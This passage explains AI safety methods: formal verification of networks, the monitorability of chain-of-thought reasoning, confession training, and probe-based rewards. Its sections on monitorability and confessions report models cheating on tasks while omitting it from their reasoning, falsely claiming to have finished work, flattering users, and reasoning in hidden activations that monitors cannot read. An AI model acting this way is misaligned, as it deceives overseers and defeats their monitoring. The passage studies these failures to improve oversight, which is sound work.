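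Someone with access to the weights can also retrain the model on the missing subject. Roland and colleagues tested this with about 500,000 tokens of text per subject and expect more text to bring back part of the capability, even in filtered models. A developer that publishes the weights has to delete the sensitive modules first, since anyone could switch them back on. Users without access to the weights can paste the missing information into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are, and recommend combining removal with other safeguards.

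## Networks trained so that properties can be proved

After developers switch off a group of neurons, they still check the result with test questions, which cover only the inputs that somebody tried. For some networks, they can also prove that every input in a stated set gives an acceptable output. How hard the proof is depends heavily on how they trained the network.

### What a proof covers

The loan network from the section on debugging computes a score, with amounts in tens of thousands:

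score = max(0, income − debt) − 2 × max(0, debt − 3) − 3.5

The bank approves anyone with a score above zero. Suppose it wants to be sure that the network refuses everyone who owes more than 35,000 and earns at most 80,000. For all these people, income minus debt is below 4.5, so the first term is below 4.5. Debt minus 3 is above 0.5, so the second term subtracts more than 1. The score is therefore below 4.5 − 1 − 3.5 = 0, and the network refuses them all.

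This argument covers every applicant in the group, including those nobody would think to test. In general, a proof about a network establishes a statement of the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) meets the condition P

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove such a statement or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. The bank's written rule has no income limit, and the statement is false without one. Someone who earns 100,000 and owes 40,000 scores 6 − 2 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the network approves a loan that the rule forbids, an error that did not show up in tests on the five applicants.

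A proof that a property holds for every input in a given set rules out failures within that set, whereas passing ten thousand tests only puts a statistical limit on the failure rate. The proof does not cover inputs outside the set.

Proofs also help with debugging, because engineers can rerun the verifier after a repair. The first repair of the loan network raised the weight of neuron 1 to 1.2. Someone who earns 80,000 and owes 36,000 then scores 1.2 × 4.4 − 1.2 − 3.5 = 0.58, and the bank wrongly approves the loan. A verifier would find this fault, but the old tests miss it because only one test applicant, D, owes more than 35,000, and the repaired network still refuses D.

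### A proof by hand

Both hidden neurons in the loan network are *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) neurons. A ReLU neuron is off when its sum is negative, and outputs zero. It is on when its sum is positive, and outputs the sum unchanged. If the state of every neuron is known, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, and standard methods quickly find the formula's largest value. A neuron that is on for some inputs in X and off for others leaves two formulas to check. Two such neurons can leave four, and n can leave 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

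Suppose a network sets the speed of a pump from a sensor reading x between 0 and 2, and the speed must never exceed 3:

neuron 1 = max(0, x + 1)

neuron 2 = max(0, 1 − x)

speed = neuron 1 + neuron 2

A verifier usually starts with *interval arithmetic*, which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network instead of a single number. The sum in neuron 1 lies between 1 and 3, so it is always on. The sum in neuron 2 lies between −1 and 1, so its state is uncertain and its activation lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two highest activations gives a speed of up to 4, which is too high to prove the limit. These two activations cannot both occur, because neuron 1 reaches 3 only when x is 2 and neuron 2 reaches 1 only when x is 0, but interval arithmetic does not track how both neurons depend on x.

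The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 1, where neuron 2 changes state:

- For x from 0 to 1, neuron 2 is on, and the speed is (x + 1) + (1 − x) = 2.
- For x from 1 to 2, neuron 2 is off, and the speed is x + 1, which is at most 3.

The speed stays within the limit in both cases, which completes the proof.

Suppose the engineers change neuron 2's weight for x from −1 to −0.5. Its sum, 1 − 0.5x, lies between 0 and 1 and is never negative, so both neurons have fixed states and the proof needs only one case. The speed is (x + 1) + (1 − 0.5x) = 2 + 0.5x, which is at most 3. In a network with 20 uncertain neurons, fixing all their states would reduce the possible cases from about a million to one.

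The new weight also changes the speed the network sets at a reading of 1, from 2 to 2.5. If 2 was the right speed, the engineers have made the proof easier but the network less accurate.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

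Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every combination of distance, angle and speed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier for such networks and proves that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Reluplex postpones splitting cases as long as it can. It searches for a counterexample using the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. At first it ignores the link between each neuron's sum and its activation, so a sum of −2 may temporarily go with an activation of 1. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, which often settles their cases too.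 Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

On eight simple questions, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within the four-hour limit for each question. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties that matter in flight. Two of them require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours altogether. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

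Reluplex also found a fault in one network, which was supposed either to advise "clear of conflict" or to continue a weak left turn. For one input, the network did neither. Simulations had already shown that it disagreed with the original table there, and the developers planned to retrain it.

### Training for fewer uncertain neurons

The ACAS Xu developers trained their networks first and looked for proofs afterwards. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues made ease of proof a goal of training in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). They wanted to prove that an image network still gives the right answer when every pixel changes by up to a small amount, ε. A neuron is *stable* for a picture if it stays on, or stays off, for all these changes. Xiao and colleagues point out that a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them unstable, is probably much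 easier to verify than one with 200 neurons, all unstable.

Xiao and colleagues first removed weights. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using pictures altered to fool it. With an hour per picture, the verifier could prove only 19% of the first 100 test pictures safe. When they also penalised large weights during training and deleted the smallest ones afterwards, the verifier could prove 89% safe within two minutes each, and the network's ordinary accuracy dropped only from 99.2% to 99.0%. Sparse weights help verifiers as well as human readers because they leave fewer quantities to track.

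The second step was a penalty for unstable neurons. For each neuron, training adds

−tanh(1 + u × l)

where u and l are the highest and lowest values that interval arithmetic allows for the neuron's sum, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If u is positive and l is negative, the neuron may change state, and their product is negative. For neuron 2 of the pump network, u is 1 and l is −1, so the penalty is −tanh(0) = 0. After the change of weight, l is 0 and the penalty drops to −tanh(1) = −0.76. Training looks for low totals, so it favours weights like the second one.

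On the handwritten digits, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A stronger penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, where verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. When each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255, the share of pictures with a proof rose from 7% to 20%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 51% to 40%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network may need more unstable neurons to learn this task well.

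Larger networks were also harder to verify, even when they seemed at least as safe. For the largest changes to the digits, a larger network resisted a strong attack on 93% of pictures, slightly more than the smaller one, but the verifier found proofs for 60%, compared with 81% for the smaller network. A low rate of proofs can therefore mean that the verifier ran out of time, not that the network is unsafe.

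### Training on interval bounds

Another approach trains a network on the worst outputs that interval arithmetic allows. For a picture of a cat, the training program calculates the lowest possible score for "cat" and the highest possible score for every other label. It then adjusts the weights as if the network had produced those scores. The trained network tends to have narrow intervals, so a verifier can often find a proof quickly.

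This reduces accuracy because the intervals overestimate the worst case. In the pump example, interval arithmetic gives a maximum speed of 4, but the true maximum is 3. Training on that figure would keep shrinking the network's weights even though the pump's speed already stays within its limit.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for recent networks trained by a method that combines interval bounds with attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2 out of 255 classified 83.5% of pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the result for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8, the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. These figures are much better than those of 2018, but ordinary networks have exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 for about a decade,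 so the guarantee still lowers accuracy by far more than most developers would accept.

Even these networks can be slow to verify. A wider version of the first one classified slightly more pictures correctly (85.4%), but the verifier found proofs for fewer of them (60.3%). The verifier had still not reached a result after 1,000 seconds on 14% of the pictures, compared with 7% for the narrower version.

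### The scale of verification in 2026

The competition had 13 entrants and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, a university project called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

| Type of network | Number of weights | Proved by the winner | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
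|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The original proofs took up to several days.

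The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights were harder to verify than a classifier with 138 million. Their attention layers multiply activations together, and the products are harder to bound than the output of a ReLU neuron. The size of the input set also affects the difficulty. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

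In one group of problems, a program rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs with more unstable neurons, which makes its properties harder to prove. Two networks can therefore behave identically while only one is practical to verify, so designers have some room to make proofs easier without changing what a network does.

Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the entrants received penalties for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples, including one penalty for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the winner's 123. That may be a real advance, but the problem set excludes most cases with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof could have gone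 unnoticed.

Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for a network when it runs if an output lies very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

The largest networks in the competition are far smaller than a modern language model. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, is about 500 times the size of VGG-16 and nearly a million times the size of the vision transformers. The proofs for VGG-16 also cover only small changes to particular pictures, not every possible input.

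### Proofs from explanations

Most verifiers compute bounds from a network's weights without analyzing how the network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a model computes its answers. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers aimed to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, a much broader claim than one about changes to a single picture.

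There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. This method requires no understanding of the model, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

Gross and colleagues found that the models use a simple method. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses part of this explanation checks only lists with at most three different numbers and uses the worst results to bound the results for other lists.

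| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out has the most harmful value possible, as in an ablation with the worst possible replacement. If ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by 0.1, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1, even if the shifts mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of small errors as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

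Among 102 ways of constructing a proof, those that produced shorter proofs used more understanding of the model. There was also suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations lose less accuracy as the proof gets shorter.

The method can therefore also test explanations. In the replication of the sparse-circuit experiments, pruning produced circuits that looked convincing but did not match the full model. A proof built on such a circuit would probably give a very weak guarantee, but not a false one, because it must still account for the rest of the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing explanations because they favor ones that are both accurate and simple. It also cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who later used the method.

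### Choosing the property and the inputs

Somebody has to write the condition P in mathematical terms, and it may be the wrong condition. One ACAS Xu property said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The developers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. The proofs also cover only the advice, and Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that aircraft that follow it avoid collisions.

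A hospital could require that changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in any patient record never lowers the pneumonia network's predicted risk. A verifier can check this by comparing two copies of the network. It would probably have found a counterexample before release, but only if a doctor had first thought to test for asthma.

The input set X can also differ from the inputs that people use. One of the sentence classifiers in the competition should recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which defines a point. The designers reworded each example sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in that box, including points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The box may also leave out an unusual phrasing that the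 designers did not generate, in which case the proofs do not protect a user who types it.

A large language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A verifier would have to reason about them in large groups, as Gross and colleagues did for lists of four numbers.

The properties that matter most for such models are the hardest to write down. Honesty, for example, has no accepted formal definition. If it means that every answer must be true, someone has to supply the truth for every question, and a model could still mislead people with true statements. If it means that every answer must match what the model believes, someone has to define which activations count as a belief. Developers can prove narrower properties, such as that a small filter blocks every input in a certain region, but a model with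 those properties could still deceive its users.

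## Readable reasoning, self-reports and probes as training choices

Developers can't prove that a language model is honest, but they can look for evidence in the reasoning it writes before answering, its later reports on its own conduct, and its activations. How far an inspector can trust each of these depends on how developers trained the model, especially whether they rewarded it for what the inspector later reads.

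### What written reasoning reveals

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, because its activations pass through a fixed number of layers. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Suppose a model can do one addition per token and has to add 48, 37, 25 and 16. It writes 85, then 110, then 126. If it had written 85, 120 and 136, a reader could see that it went wrong at the second addition.

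A model that can do all three additions at once can write 126 straight away, with no intermediate steps to check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that larger models do more computation per token, so more of their reasoning can stay in the activations.

The text can also omit a cause that the model did not need to write about. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model slightly favours applicants with familiar names. It might write a sensible paragraph about income and debt for every applicant without mentioning names. The bank would find the effect only by changing the name on an application and comparing the decisions.

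In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a late-2025 OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning can be useful without being a complete account. Most purposes depend instead on *monitorability*, a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. This depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a model that reasons in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

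### Reasoning in hidden activations

Designers can also let a model reason without writing anything. In one such design, the model feeds a set of activations back in as its next input instead of first choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A set of 4,096 activations of 16 bits each can carry about 65,000 bits, but people can't read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that these designs limit what an observer can see even when nothing in training encourages the model to hide its reasoning.

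A *looped transformer* is a smaller change. It passes the activations through the same layers several times before writing each token, so 40 layers used four times perform as many layer computations as 160 layers used once. The model still writes text, but it can do more computation between tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of this design in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several AI safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

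If a model reasons entirely in activations, a monitor without tools for reading them has access only to the model's actions and answers. Guan and colleagues estimated how much this would weaken monitoring by hiding the reasoning from some of their monitors. Monitors given only actions and answers did much worse than those given only the reasoning. Monitors given everything generally did best.

### Measuring monitorability

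Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, in which a second model reads what the first one wrote or did and answers a question about it. The score, called g-mean², is

(share of positive cases the monitor flags) × (share of negative cases it clears)

In a test for cheating, a monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work has a g-mean² of 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95). A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because if a model cheats in 1% of cases, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but catches no cheating. Its g-mean² is 0.

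The evaluations need a right answer to compare with the monitor's, and Guan and colleagues obtained it in three ways:

- In outcome tests, the result reveals what the model did. If it passes every test on a programming task that has no honest solution, it must have cheated.
- In process tests, experts list every known way to solve a problem. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travelled 1,000 metres before it decayed. A correct answer almost certainly used one of three routes through the theory of relativity, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning.
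- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer.

Intervention tests are harder to score because a model may have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model that guesses among four options picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must then have caused at least

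(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

of the hinted answers. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in 71% of them gets full marks for this part of the score. The real share could be higher. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint caused 94% of these answers (0.8/0.85), so a monitor with full marks could still have missed almost a quarter of them.

The Google DeepMind paper *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler measure. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. This works on any existing reasoning, but in the loan example the paragraph about income and debt might get full marks on both. Emmons and colleagues recommend their measure as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

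### What affected the scores in 2025

Most of the leading models that Guan and colleagues tested were fairly monitorable, and models that wrote longer reasoning were generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The evidence for this trade-off comes from a family of models that OpenAI trained only once each, and one of them did not fit the trend.

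In the two large reinforcement learning runs that Guan and colleagues examined, monitorability rose at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip in the middle of one run. They also trained a model to write reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its overall monitorability score dropped sharply. When they instead penalised mentions of three particular topics, the score fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer with fewer evaluations could have missed the change.

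OpenAI reports very low monitorability for flattery, the fault that led it to withdraw the GPT-4o update. In this test, the model judges whether the person in a real-life anecdote behaved badly, and the researchers vary either the user's opinion of the case or whether the user is that person. Monitors also missed some cases in which a model falsely claimed to have finished a task, probably because the model doesn't need to reason to make such a claim.

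Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, gave monitors more to read and improved the scores. The improvement was smaller when monitors received only the model's reply, without the new reasoning behind it.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have found the reasoning of other OpenAI models easier to read. OpenAI has since released most of the evaluations and the code for the score, so other developers can repeat the tests.

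### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the decline on the standard evaluations comes from shorter reasoning, which often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also writes empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, most of the difference between the models disappeared for longer reasoning.

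Some of it remained. In one test, the model diagnoses a patient, and the prompt sometimes includes the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but its reasoning gave medical grounds that appeared independent of the patient's opinion. The bank's loan model had the same problem. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

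Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long a person would need.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and text that a model can reshape on request is less reliable for monitoring. OpenAI tests this control with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A few months earlier, OpenAI had published a more hopeful result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

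OpenAI doesn't yet know why control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase. Control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The reassuring result from 2025 may therefore not hold for later training runs, although it concerned a different measure.

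This control has limits, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning that a difficult task requires. OpenAI released the model because it broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. The company says it will not accept a further decline past a certain point unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is investigating probes and other activation monitors as alternatives, and training that encourages readable reasoning.

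### Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning

Several developers try to hide a model's reasoning from the *grader*, the program or model that assigns rewards during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and says so in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning gives this attempt 0, but gives 1 to a second attempt that cheats in the same way without mentioning it, so training favours leaving out the admission. A grader that sees only the code gives both attempts the same reward, which removes that incentive.

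The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of several recent models. It reports in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is chain of thought and RL is reinforcement learning) that it found no clear loss of monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time.

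Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also examined OpenAI's evidence before publication, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shown that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the rewards and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, but described a harm that these checks would miss. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only 15 attempts in a million would be affected. The training run was so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire, and the rest of its reasoning would look the same. The reviewer tentatively put the probability of this kind of suppression at 3%.

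Hiding the reasoning from graders removes one known pressure on it, but may not be enough to keep it readable. Redwood Research notes that training on answers alone can change the reasoning too, since the same network writes both. Developers also train some models on text from earlier ones, which can pass on habits of unreadable reasoning. The reviewer thinks either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Developers therefore still have to measure monitorability during each training run.

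### Training a model to confess

In confession training, developers grade the text that an inspector will read, but only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

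Suppose an answer contains a faked result, but the grader doesn't notice and gives it 0.9. If one reward covered both the answer and the model's self-report, admitting the fake might lower the total to 0.2, and the model would learn to deny it. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its 0.9 and an honest report gets its own high score.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met this requirement.

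OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it did not confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke them in 40% of cases, that share was 11% (4.4/40), and if it broke them in only 10%, the share was 44%. Anyone who wants to rely on confessions therefore also needs to know how often the model broke instructions. They also need to know how often it confessed to violations that had not happened, since each false confession takes time to investigate.

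According to OpenAI, almost all the misses occurred because the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not recognised its mistake. This is better than deliberate lying, but it means that confessions are weakest for faults like the asthma pattern. A model that has learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of death has broken no instruction it was given, so its confession would have no violation to report.

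In another experiment, OpenAI tested the effect of poor grading by using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit this grader, so its answers got higher scores while becoming less accurate. But its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge. That seems plausible when the evidence is in the answer, as with the word counts, but less certain for claims about the model's motives, which the judge can't check.

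Confessions also worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning, so they might remain useful if models come to write less of it. But the experiment used relatively little computation and data, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept. Training can also make self-reports less honest. AuditBench, for example, trained its models to deny the faults planted in them.

### Goodfire's case for using probes in training

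Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them while a model is still learning. Its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and start again, seeing what the model has learned only after each round of training.

The essay's example is a text that solves simple mathematics problems in pirate speech. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics, but also starts to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split the change each text would make to the model into parts with readable labels. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the mathematics and reject the pirate speech. Developers of a medical model might similarly try to reject a change linked to asthma, if somebody recognised it. Goodfire admits its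 present methods can shape only fairly simple behaviour.

A probe can also supply a reward when checking answers directly is too expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. All the researchers work at Goodfire, so these are the company's own results.

They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, and a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each claim in Gemma's answers as supported or false with the help of web searches. The method then had four steps:

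1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates from Gemma's activations whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct it.
3. Two further probes estimate whether a withdrawal or correction has solved the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards Gemma for good withdrawals and corrections.

The reward was the product of three scores:

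reward = readability × relevance × probe score

A correction that pleases the probe but makes no sense gets a low total, because one factor is close to zero.

The main safeguard was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processed the new version's text. Training couldn't change the copy's activations directly, so the new version could raise its reward only by writing different text.

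### Results of the hallucination experiment

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The other 48 depended on probes that keep checking for false claims while the model is in use. For each suspect claim, the program generates 32 possible responses and uses the probes to choose one. These corrections accounted for 13 points directly. Another 35 came from inserting them while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

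The original Gemma also improved by roughly 31% with the probes and inserted corrections but no extra training. A developer could therefore get about half the benefit by using probes only as monitors.

In the complete system, the probes still caught only 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the false claims they caught, Gemma corrected 22% and properly withdrew another 36%, so the system dealt properly with about 32 of every 100 false claims.

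The method's advantage is its low cost. The probe rewards cost about $3,800 in computing over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web searches would have cost about $344,000.

They also checked for side effects. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not become more accurate by saying less. Most standard test scores barely changed, although the score on one test of general knowledge dropped from 69.2% to 67.2%. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's.

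Gemini provided the probe labels and the final accuracy figures, so its mistakes could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this problem. They also say the probes might stop working with more training than the study used.

### When the signal becomes a target

Critics of Goodfire's plan argue that the company overlooks an advantage of guess-and-check, which is that a clean reading from a probe never used in training is some evidence that the model is sound. If developers use the probe as a reward, a clean reading may show only that the model has learned to produce clean readings. Goodfire acknowledges that simple forms of this training can make the probe less effective without removing the unwanted behaviour.

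The company replies that the danger depends on the method. It says that frozen copies and similar precautions have worked in its experiments so far, including over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that ruling out the whole approach now could prevent useful discoveries.

The hallucination experiment supports this reply, but in an unusually favourable case. The researchers could have Gemini check the facts on the web, which gave them a test of success that did not depend on the probes. Whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goal can't be checked this way, so if developers used a deception probe as a reward and its readings improved, they would need other evidence that the model had become more honest.

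### Reserving tools for inspection

The strictest way to preserve that evidence is to use all tools that read activations only for inspection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar proposal in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which is to treat interpretability like a test set, the examples that developers hold back from training. But developers then can't use probes to correct behaviour that is too expensive to grade in other ways.

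Goodfire proposes to train with one group of tools and test with another. Training tools run millions of times, so they need to take little compute. Sparse autoencoders are one option. Tests before release can be much slower, so they could use AI agents that investigate a model at length. If the training tools lost their value as evidence, the testing tools might still work.

How well this division works depends on how different the tools are. Suppose two tools each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults escape both, but if they miss the same faults, 10% do. Goodfire says that the most successful interpretability tools so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts. Training that made one of them unreliable could therefore affect the others, even if developers had never used those in training. Goodfire expects more flexible tools to provide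 a better independent test, but it calls all its solutions hypothetical until someone has tested them extensively.

A reserved tool can also lose value without ever supplying a reward. Suppose a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing an inspection, and developers keep retraining until a version passes. If they make 20 versions that all have the fault, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

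1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Developers who choose among versions by their test results are selecting for passing the test, even if those results are never used in training. They can reduce this effect by recording how many versions they inspected and by reserving another inspection tool for the version they intend to release. An outside inspector could hold that tool and show the developers only the final result.

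A blind audit could test whether it works to train with some inspection tools and reserve others for auditing. Researchers would plant the same fault in several models, train some of them with the first group of tools, and give the inspectors only the reserved group. If the fault remained in the models trained with tools, but inspectors found it less often there than in the other models, the training would have made the reserved tools less effective too.
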